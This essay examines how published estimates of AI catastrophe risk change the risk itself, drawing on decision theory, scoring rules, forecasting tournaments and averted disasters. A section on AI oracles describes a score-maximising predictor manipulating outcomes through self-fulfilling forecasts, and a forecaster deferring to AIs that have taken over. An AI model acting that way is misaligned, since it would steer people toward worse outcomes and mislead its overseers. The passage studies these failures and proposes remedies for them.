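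Even a reasoner who can learn from repeated experience may end up making forecasts that cause harm. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecasts, partly because its forecasts frighten depositors. Its honest reporters therefore keep raising their numbers, which causes still more runs. The executives tell them to take 10% off, but then the numbers are no longer probabilities, and viewers who notice the change can add the 10% back, as listeners discount a P(doom) they think is exaggerated.

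Besides, people usually cannot choose their beliefs this way. One forum reader compared the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God for the possible reward, and pointed out that someone who only pretends to believe hasn't met the condition. But people can choose what to do, and if they trust themselves to do it, their beliefs about the outcome will follow. A jumper who trains for a month has better reason to be confident than one who repeats "I will get across".

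### Predicting your own decisions

FixDT assumes that people can assign probabilities to their own actions. Philosophers have disputed this for decades, and the dispute also appears in arguments about P(doom). The critic who compared P(doom) to a couple exchanging odds on their divorce also asked readers for the probability that they would say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next sixty seconds. One reader replied that it was near zero, since they were alone and typing and had no reason to speak. The critic agreed about the number but said that it followed from a choice. Readers can decide whether to say the word, so they don't need to guess as an onlooker would.

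Levi (2007) defends the strongest version of this idea in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. He argues that while people are deciding between options, they should not assign probabilities to which one they will choose.

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to halt AI development and prefers to halt it. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays £100 if the minister orders the halt. The minister should be willing to pay anything up to £100, because they can buy the ticket, order the halt and collect. If the price people will pay measures their credence, the minister must be certain of ordering the halt. But then carrying on is no longer a real possibility, and the minister has nothing left to decide. The same would be true of every choice between a better option and a worse one, so rules of rational choice would never exclude an option that was still possible. Levi avoids this by not assigning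 probabilities to the options a person is deciding between. He grants that a person could have such probabilities without contradicting themselves, but calls them useless in deliberation.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), had questioned this argument. Someone may be willing to buy the ticket and order the halt together, but hesitate to buy the ticket alone because they doubt they will go through with the order. Levi answers that someone with such doubts does not fully control the choice, and so is not choosing in his sense of the word. This answer is consistent, but it makes the thesis much less important, since few political leaders have that much control over whether they carry out a plan.

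Joyce had also rejected the way Levi measures belief, and argued that people need beliefs about their own acts to be free agents. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), replies to most of the arguments for the thesis and warns that accepting it would cause trouble throughout probability theory. The usual formula for the probability of doom given a halt divides the probability of both by the probability of a halt. A minister with no probability for a halt could not use this formula, but would need to know the risk given a halt. Levi's supporters could avoid the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic, which would be a reasonable way to advise a minister but departs from the standard theory.

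Liu and Price (2018) think part of the thesis is right. When I ask myself whether I will order a halt, I usually answer by considering whether I should, not by studying myself as an outsider would. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they add that the two sides often mean different things by "prediction", "intention" and "belief", and that Joyce accepts much the same principle but words it differently.

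Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* makes the most useful contribution to the debate about doom, with two examples in which I have a 30% chance of running a marathon. In one, I need to win a place in a lottery. In the other, I need to keep up my training, and I have kept about 30% of my past resolutions to exercise. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but I would be wrong to think about them in the same way, because only the training is up to me. If I treat my laziness as bad luck, I may well cause my failure.

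Vavova does not conclude that I should ignore the 30%. Smokers who know how few people manage to quit can arrange help and avoid quitting during a stressful month. Likewise, a government that has often broken its promises on technology should treat its record as a reason to let inspectors in and to make a halt hard for its successors to cancel, not as proof that it cannot keep the halt.

An outsider can still predict what a person will do, but showing the person the prediction may make it wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical man, Bob, who does the opposite of any prediction he sees, much as Harel's wheat growers set out to prove the economist wrong. Someone who knew everything about Bob could predict his actions in secret, but could not show him a correct prediction.

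The claim that nobody can have a credence about what they control is too strong. Even if Levi is right, his point applies only to a person's own options, and only while they are choosing. A minister deciding whether to order a halt could still believe that the risk is 10% with a halt and 80% without one. The minister would lack only an overall estimate of the risk, which the decision doesn't require. Nearly everyone else has no such decision to make, and can form an ordinary credence about what ministers will do.

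### One person and eight billion

The puzzle of the self-undermining belief almost disappears for an individual, because one person's belief barely changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 60% minus half of the average belief, as in the first example of a response function, and eight billion people count equally in the average. If one of them goes from total disbelief to certainty, the probability of doom falls by less than one in ten billion. An individual can therefore treat the risk as fixed when deciding what to believe.

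The individual's correct belief then usually differs from the fixed point of 40%. If the average belief is 10% and will stay there, the risk is 55%, and a lone forecaster who says 55% is right, even though the risk would fall to 32.5% if everyone believed it was 55%.

The puzzle applies fully to humanity as a whole, because no one else can keep the risk constant. A commenter on *stop talking about p doom* makes the same point without mathematics, saying that the risk depends on our collective response, which could raise or lower it dramatically.

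People who discuss P(doom) online have argued about which of these two points of view to take. One used to tell others that it makes no sense to state a probability that depends on your own actions. They would ask whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent, which he admitted was a good answer. Another participant estimated that P(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their own best and worst future choices. They thought even their maximum effort for or against an international agreement would hardly change the chance of one.

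The other side argues that people's decisions are correlated. When I decide whether to campaign for a halt, thousands of people with similar values and information are making the same decision, and we will probably reach similar conclusions. My choice does not cause theirs, but it is evidence of what they will choose. One participant accused the sceptics of a mistake typical of causal decision theory, counting only what their own acts cause, and said that they can make a real difference as part of a group that reasons alike. Some people give the same reason for voting, although a single vote almost never decides an election.

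A sceptic replied that almost no two reasoning processes are linked in this way. Someone else answered that similar processes usually share an origin, as people do through evolution and culture, and that the link is stronger when the shared origin is closer. The sceptic partly conceded but still thought the link weakens very quickly as differences add up.

The sceptics are right about credences. Even if people's decisions are correlated, the effect is limited by the number and power of the people who reason alike. Suppose each person who campaigns lowers the risk by 0.0001 percentage points. If 10,000 people decide as I do, we lower it by one point, which is much less than the uncertainty in anybody's P(doom). To lower it by 30 points, my decision would have to correlate with those of 300,000 equally effective people, or of a few people who run governments and AI companies. Those leaders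 have different information and different things to lose, so my choice is weak evidence of theirs.

But an individual's choices can still matter. In a population of eight billion, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves about 800,000 lives on average. A person's influence on the risk can therefore be far too small to affect what they should believe about it, but large enough to determine what they should do. People who want to persuade others to act don't need to appeal to correlation, although it may provide a further reason.

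The sceptics' figures also apply only to ordinary people. Another participant argued that if companies increasingly use their most capable systems internally, fewer and fewer people will be able to affect the outcome, so almost nobody else has any reason to care. The premise is plausible, but if it is true, those few people's choices matter more, and voters, employees and regulators can still put pressure on them.

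### A forecaster, a head of government and a public

A lone forecaster should believe what the evidence supports, including evidence about how other people are likely to respond, and can ignore the effect of their own belief. The few forecasters who are trusted widely enough to change many minds by publishing an estimate need to allow for that effect when they choose which figure to publish. A forecaster can still campaign against the risk without expecting the campaign to succeed.

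A head of government who is deciding on a halt should start from the risk under each policy. Suppose the risk is 80% without an effective halt and 10% with one, and the leader's support would raise the chance of an effective halt from 10% to 60%. That support would cut the total risk from 73% to 38%. The 73% forecast is high partly because forecasters expect the leader not to support a halt, so it would be a mistake for the leader to conclude from it that the world probably won't halt, and to carry on for that reason. The leader does need to predict what rivals will do, but that should include how they would respond to an offer to halt together.

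A public can choose institutions that help it settle on a good belief about the risk, even though it cannot choose the belief directly. It should look for a belief that will remain correct once people share it and, if there are several, prefer the one that leads to the lowest risk. To reach that belief, people need good reason to expect one another to act, and a poll or a frightening estimate is not enough.

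The public should also avoid rules that tie a halt to the total risk, because the total falls as soon as the halt works. Governments could instead agree to keep a halt in place as long as the risk without one is at least 50%. In the treaty example, that risk would still be 80% after the halt began, so the halt would continue and the total risk would stay at 10%. Everyone could then believe the 10% figure without making it false.

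## Scoring forecasts that affect their own outcome

Governments that want to base policy on estimates of AI risk have to decide which forecasters to trust. They could score forecasters on past predictions and reward the best ones. But the usual scoring rules reward honesty only if forecasters cannot affect the outcome, and a widely believed P(doom) could affect it. Forecasters who correctly predicted doom also could not be rewarded, because nobody would be left to pay them.

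### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The most familiar scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the same squared error used in the examples of Alice and the jumper. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster's true credence is q but they publish p. They expect the penalty (1 − p)² with probability q and the penalty p² with probability 1 − q. Their expected penalty is therefore

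q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if p equals q. The term q(1 − q) measures how hard the event is to predict, and it is largest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who cannot affect the event cannot change q(1 − q), so they do best by publishing q. With a true credence of 30%, for example, they expect a penalty of 0.21 if they publish 30% and 0.25 if they publish 50%.

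Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on such rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, stated this assumption in 1956.

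### When the forecast changes the risk

Now suppose that everyone believes whatever the forecaster publishes, and that the risk responds as in the earlier example, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Only 40% stays correct once everyone believes it. The forecaster knows all this, so their credence after publishing p is f(p), which takes the place of q:

1. The expected penalty is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².
2. Multiplying out gives f(p)(1 − 2p) + p².
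3. Putting in the response gives (0.6 − 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p².
4. This equals 0.6 − 1.2p − 0.5p + p² + p², or 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p².
5. The slope of this curve is −1.7 + 4p, which is zero at p = 0.425.

The forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 42.5%, despite knowing that the risk will then be 38.75%. The published figure is therefore 3.75 percentage points too high.

They expect a penalty of 0.24 if they publish 40% and 0.23875 if they publish 42.5%. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, which adds about 0.0014 to the penalty, but it also pushes the risk further below 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the penalty by about 0.0027.

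The gain is tiny, and here the exaggeration slightly lowers the risk. The incentive is worse with the weaker response f(p) = 0.95 − 0.1p. The estimate that stays correct is about 86.4%, but the best-scoring estimate is 83.3%, which raises the risk from about 86.4% to 86.7%. A forecaster who cared only about their score would understate the danger, because doom is easier to predict when it is closer to certain.

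*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a general formula for the error. For the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p exceeds the resulting risk by the slope of f times (p − 0.5), unless that forecast is 0 or 1. The error disappears only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or is 50%. The post also compares the forecaster to a trader who buys contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader who has already bought many contracts cheaply gains if the event becomes more likely, so if buying one more would make it more likely, the trader may do so even when the price is too high.

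When several estimates would each stay correct after people responded to them, the one furthest from 50% gets the best expected Brier score. A forecaster scored this way therefore has the same reason to choose the bleakest estimate as a public that cares only about accuracy.

### How general the problem is

A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no effect on the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule, there is some way the event's probability could respond to the forecast such that the only self-consistent forecast (one that equals the probability it leads to) does not get the best score. If the response is smooth and chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent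 unless it is 0 or 1.

If an event has only two possible outcomes and the effect of forecasts is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a strong guarantee, the stakes must vary enormously from one forecast to another. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small misreport near 67% and a few cents for the same misreport near 50%.

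With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. That matters for P(doom), because a forecaster might want to give separate probabilities for extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated responses, the error was substantial, with an average straight-line distance of 0.10 between the forecast probabilities and the resulting ones.

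Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a forecast stable if, given the outcomes it produces, no other forecast would score better. A forecast is optimal if it scores best when we judge each forecast by the outcomes it would produce. In the worked example, 40% is stable and 42.5% is optimal.

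Companies often retrain their models as new data come in. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges on a stable model if the penalty has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Under these conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. Without them, retraining may never converge, much as the forecaster in the treaty example alternates forever between 10% and 80%.

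Neither property guarantees a useful forecast. In his 2025 paper, Perdomo constructs a case in which forecasts match the outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in those outcomes. A school could correctly tell every student that they had a 50% chance of dropping out, even though other forecasts would have made the outcomes much easier to predict. But some of those other forecasts might score well by guaranteeing that particular students drop out.

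Later research considers several forecasters at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, cites work on games between predictors that influence the same data. This setting is closer to the debate about P(doom), in which many people publish estimates and no single one determines what the public believes.

### Repairing the incentives

Forecasters can instead give the risk under each policy, which depends much less on what people believe. But the usual scores can still reward dishonesty. Suppose the risk is 50% with a halt to AI development and 75% without one, and a government will choose whichever policy has the lower forecast risk. If a forecaster reports both figures honestly, the government halts development and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says that the risk with a halt is 80%, the government doesn't halt development.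 The forecaster is then scored on the accurate figure of 75%, and the expected penalty is only 0.19. The false figure is never tested, because there is no halt.

These numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work on decisions in general. The researchers prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot reliably prevent this kind of manipulation, and they propose two remedies.

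One approach is to pay forecasters according to how well the resulting decision turns out, so they have no reason to talk the government out of a good policy. They could still publish a wrong figure if it left the decision unchanged, so Boeken and colleagues add a small payment for accuracy. This payment must be small enough that forecasters can't gain by causing a worse decision, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly how much better the best policy is than the others.

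The other remedy removes the reward for making events more predictable. In the worked example, subtracting f(p)(1 − f(p)) from the expected penalty leaves (p − f(p))², or (1.5p − 0.6)², which is zero only at p = 40%. The scorer does not know f(p), though, and has to estimate this correction from outcomes. The method needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs. A health service could collect these from its patients, but nobody could collect them for the AI transition, because it cannot be repeated.

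Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition between forecasters. If each forecaster's payment is their own score minus a rival's, persuading the government to choose a more predictable policy helps both equally, so neither gains by it. This would be a practical way to reward forecasts of what different AI policies would do over the next few years, though somebody must still be able to observe the result and pay.

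### Bets on extinction

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and scoring forecasts of extinction raises a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is 30%, publishes a probability p, and receives a Brier score only if people survive. The penalty is p² if people survive and zero otherwise, so the expected penalty is 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0. Any forecaster who wasn't certain of extinction would therefore do best to publish 0%.

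A prediction market has the same defect. A contract that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless to a buyer who wants to spend the money. A sceptic could instead pay a worried person £100 today in return for a larger sum in 2050 if they are both alive. But the worried person wouldn't have to repay an ordinary loan after extinction either, so the terms they accept may depend more on how easily they can borrow than on their P(doom).

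The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100 (lbiii, 2024), and its forecast has since stood at 2%. Metaculus awards points instead of money, but forecasters who correctly predicted this outcome would almost certainly be dead and unable to use either. Many users may still answer sincerely, but they would do so because they care about being honest, since the scoring doesn't reward it.

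Oesterheld and colleagues find that if every trader is small, prices end up close to self-consistent forecasts in a market on something people will live to see, such as a new law. A large trader might profit from moving the price enough to affect the event, but a small trader cannot move it that far.

### The tournament of 2022

The most ambitious attempt to get around the missing payoff was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. (An overview by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps the two numbers, but also lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions.)

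Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022) that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow. For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange (Astral Codex Ten, *The extinction tournament*).

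Reciprocal scoring lets forecasters be scored within months and gives them no incentive to make doom more or less likely. But it rewards them for predicting other people's opinions. It could also create a new self-fulfilling prediction, because a participant who predicted that the others would say 1% could score higher by persuading them to say it.

In practice, hardly anyone changed their mind. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

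| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring | 3% | 0.24% |

So people who were good at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar says this might make the low estimates more credible, but points out that superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted one another well. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate was typical could score well without special skill. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth.

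How researchers ask for small probabilities can affect the estimates more than whom they ask. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a related survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the answer format probably affected the tournament's participants less.

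The core wording of the AI question was "What is the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction", followed by the population threshold and the dates. This wording contains no instruction to allow for the effects of forecasts, including the forecaster's own. But because it sets no condition, a careful participant should still have included whatever they expected people to do about the danger. Some clearly did, since the arguments for low estimates included that regulation would reduce the risk, and that people would see the danger of giving AI control of critical systems and refuse to do so. A forecast of 0.38% may therefore rest partly on the expectation that other people will be worried.

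### What followed

Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

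This does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than simply predicting no change. Both groups had also expected too much progress in climate technology. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. But the mistakes about AI weaken any argument for a low P(doom) that depends on AI progressing slowly.

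The answers to the next group of questions are due in 2030. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. In November 2025 the institute launched a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI roughly every month.

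Questions that resolve before any catastrophe let forecasters collect a payoff, but published forecasts can affect those outcomes too. For example, a forecast of whether a leading company will pause training by 2028 may influence the company's decision.

### AI systems as forecasters

Some researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. But if developers train an oracle to get the best possible score, it could raise its score by giving answers that make the world more predictable. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns that the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones where humans are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI.

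Abram Demski explored a similar danger in a parable about a company that builds Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose only task is to predict accurately. The staff realise that it could do this by making self-fulfilling prophecies, even if nobody gives it the goal of influencing people. If several predictions would each come true once people heard them, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the machine makes.

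One proposed remedy is a predictor that estimates what would happen if nobody read its answer. Developers could train it by hiding some of its answers at random and grading only those. For P(doom), its answer would be like the lone forecaster's 55% in the earlier example, which is far too high if everyone comes to believe it. Users would have to treat the answer as an estimate of the risk if nobody saw the forecast.

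Another remedy is to change how the system learns. In the worked example, the slope of the expected penalty is 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the response. The second term is the reward or penalty for changing the risk. Developers can leave it out of training by treating each outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast. That leaves 2(p − f(p)), which is zero at 40%.

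*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* develops this idea and observes that the starting point helps determine which self-consistent forecast the system reaches. In the example with resignation, a system that started slightly above 67% would drift towards 90%. It would have no incentive to prefer the bleaker future, but that would not make people any better off.

Training on distant events is harder still, because developers cannot wait decades to grade each answer. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a system that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. Such a system might forecast next week accurately but give impressive-sounding nonsense about next year, because during training developers graded its long-range answers only by a quick judgement of quality.

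Arun proposes dividing a long forecast into short ones. To forecast a November election, developers ask the system in August what it will predict in September, in September what it will predict in October, and in October what the result will be. They grade each answer against the next, and the October answer against the result. If the system could foresee a mistake in its October forecast, it would have the same reason to avoid that mistake in October. Its best strategy should therefore be to try to predict the true result at every step.

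The chain works only if somebody can check the last answer and control the reward, so it is a poor way to estimate P(doom). A system that expected an AI takeover might give whatever answer it thought the AIs in control would reward. Arun suggests using the method for events well before any takeover, such as early failures of developers' controls on AI.

Even then, the system's forecasts could cause what they predict. In one of Arun's scenarios, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will remain cautious for the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company concludes that staying cautious alone would be pointless, so it speeds up. The forecast proves accurate and earns a high score, although the companies might have stayed cautious if it had predicted that they would.

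## What can be learned from a disaster that did not happen

If humanity still exists in 2050, its survival would be strong evidence against the forecasters who gave high estimates of the risk if developers had ignored the warnings and built whatever they liked, but almost no evidence if governments had halted AI development in time.

### How much an outcome tells us

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is 1. To update a belief, we multiply its odds by the ratio. Someone with a credence of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, which is a credence of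 75%.

Kopec uses the ratio to show that publishing a prediction can change how strongly its success supports the hypothesis behind it. In the example, three voters, A, B and C, each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X has a 3/4 chance of winning when the hypothesis is true, because Y would need both of the other votes. When the hypothesis is false, X's chance is 1/4. The ratio is 3, but it changes if the voters hear the prediction and react. The last column shows what a 50% credence in the hypothesis becomes after X wins.

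| How the voters react | X's chance if the hypothesis is true | X's chance if it is false | Ratio | Credence after X wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never hear the prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B simply votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| A votes first, and B and C both vote for X if A chose Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| A votes first, and B and C both vote for X if A chose X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

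So publication can weaken, reverse or strengthen the evidence. In the third row, the prediction comes true, but this makes the hypothesis behind it less likely. An analyst who didn't know how the voters had reacted would wrongly take the win as support for the hypothesis.

If publishing a prediction completely determines the outcome, the ratio is 1 and the outcome cannot test the hypothesis. Kopec's examples are all predictions that make themselves more likely, but self-undermining predictions raise the same problems in reverse.

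### Survival with and without a response

Suppose the risk of doom without a response is 80% if the warnings about AI are right and 5% if they are wrong. An effective response would lower those risks to 10% and 2%. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings are right, and then sees that humanity has survived.

| | Chance of survival if the warners are right | Chance if they are wrong | Ratio | Credence in the warners after survival |
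|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Effective response | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% |

If nobody acts on the warnings and humanity survives, the people who gave them should lose most of their credibility. If people do act, survival should barely change the warners' credibility, since it doesn't vindicate them either.

The observer may not know whether the response worked. If they think a treaty is as likely to have been effective as to have made no difference, their credence after survival is 36%. Two people who disagreed only about the treaty could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same survival.

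The response itself can also be evidence that the warners are right, because governments are more likely to act if AI has turned out to be dangerous. If the chance of a response is 80% when the warners are right and 10% when they are wrong, learning that governments responded raises the observer's credence that they are right from 50% to 89%, and survival then lowers it to 88%. But if governments acted only because a forecaster frightened them, their action shows only that the forecaster was persuasive.

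Survival is also weak evidence against a warning until the danger has arrived. If the warners' 80% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2027 to 2050, surviving one of those years would lower a 50% credence in their view only to 48%. Survival would not test a warning like Yudkowsky's, which is about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, unless somebody had built it.

### Y2K and the countries that did little

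The Y2K problem is one of Schubert's examples of a disaster that people worked to prevent. It looks like a good test because every country faced the same deadline and some did much less about it than others. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion and concludes that it was necessary. It attributes the usual figure for worldwide spending, $500 billion, to a journalist at *Newsweek*.

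In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, yet neither suffered serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also had few problems. Quiggin thinks people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, partly because many organisations' 2000 financial year began then. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

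Italy is a weaker comparison than it seems. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reports that the much-quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italian government spending covered only the coordination office's running costs and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses. According to Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities on repairs, but apparently nobody had told the government. When Italy's coordinator began checking with key utilities, they answered, "It's been fixed." Countries that started late could also use what others had learned. In Russia, engineers ran some power stations by hand.

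In reply to part of this, Quiggin argues that if Italy could rely on other countries' experience, Australia could perhaps have done the same instead of spending A$12 billion. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but it wouldn't work as advice to everyone, because somebody had to do the early work that the others copied.

The most useful evidence came from testing the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the kind inside lifts and pumps, would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee, which is at least 2,000 times lower. So most of the feared danger from chips never existed. Older business software was different. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped without repairs. Managers who have spent heavily on repairs have a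 reason to say this, but programmers could check such claims by setting a computer's clock forward and running the old program.

Y2K was thus partly an averted disaster and partly a false alarm, in proportions that differed between systems. People still argue about it. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that researchers produced almost no peer-reviewed evaluations of the repairs.

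For human extinction, no country could serve as even an imperfect comparison, as Italy did, because all countries would survive or die together, whether or not they heeded the warning.

### The ozone layer without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which led to the end of almost all CFC production.

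In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, where production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

The chemistry in this simulation is based on laboratory measurements and atmospheric observations, but the 3% growth rate is an assumption about what people would have done, and it may be too high. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and worried customers elsewhere might have stopped buying them even without a treaty. Slower growth would have delayed the damage, so the 67% figure does not measure what the treaty prevented.

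Better evidence that the warning was right came after governments had acted on it. If CFCs caused the ozone hole, cutting them should let ozone recover in a characteristic pattern. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for that pattern. MIT News reports that they found a recovery with 95% confidence, and that its main cause was the reduction in these chemicals rather than weather or greenhouse gases.

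A single year would not have been enough to show this. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Antarctic ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, according to a 2022 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

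The ozone warning remained testable because the theory also predicted what effect the response would have. Most warnings about AI can't be tested this way if the response is a halt, because there would be no damage whose recovery could be measured.

### Two projections for one epidemic

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the virus. They called this case unlikely. They also projected about 250,000 deaths in Britain and more than a million in the United States with moderate measures, and far fewer with strict ones. Britain went into lockdown a week later. When the first wave killed tens of thousands, critics called the 510,000 figure a failed prediction, although it had assumed that nobody would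 act to slow the virus.

An unmet condition doesn't show that the number was right, either. But researchers could check some of the assumptions behind it separately. The projection assumed that about 81% of people would catch the virus and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. By the end of May 2020, more than 20,000 people had died of the virus in New York City, and antibody surveys suggested that about a fifth of the city's 8.4 million residents had been infected. That is a death rate of a little over 1% among those infected, so the projection had not exaggerated how deadly the virus was.

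It was harder to tell how many lives government action had saved. Seth Flaxman and colleagues, several of them also at Imperial, estimated that it had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May 2020. But they assumed in their model that government measures caused the whole fall in transmission, and frightened people also stay at home without an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared customer visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only seven of them.

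This is good evidence that belief in a danger can change behaviour quickly even when the law does not. It applies only partly to AI, because few people can protect themselves from it on their own.

### Famines that nobody was supposed to be able to prevent

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million.

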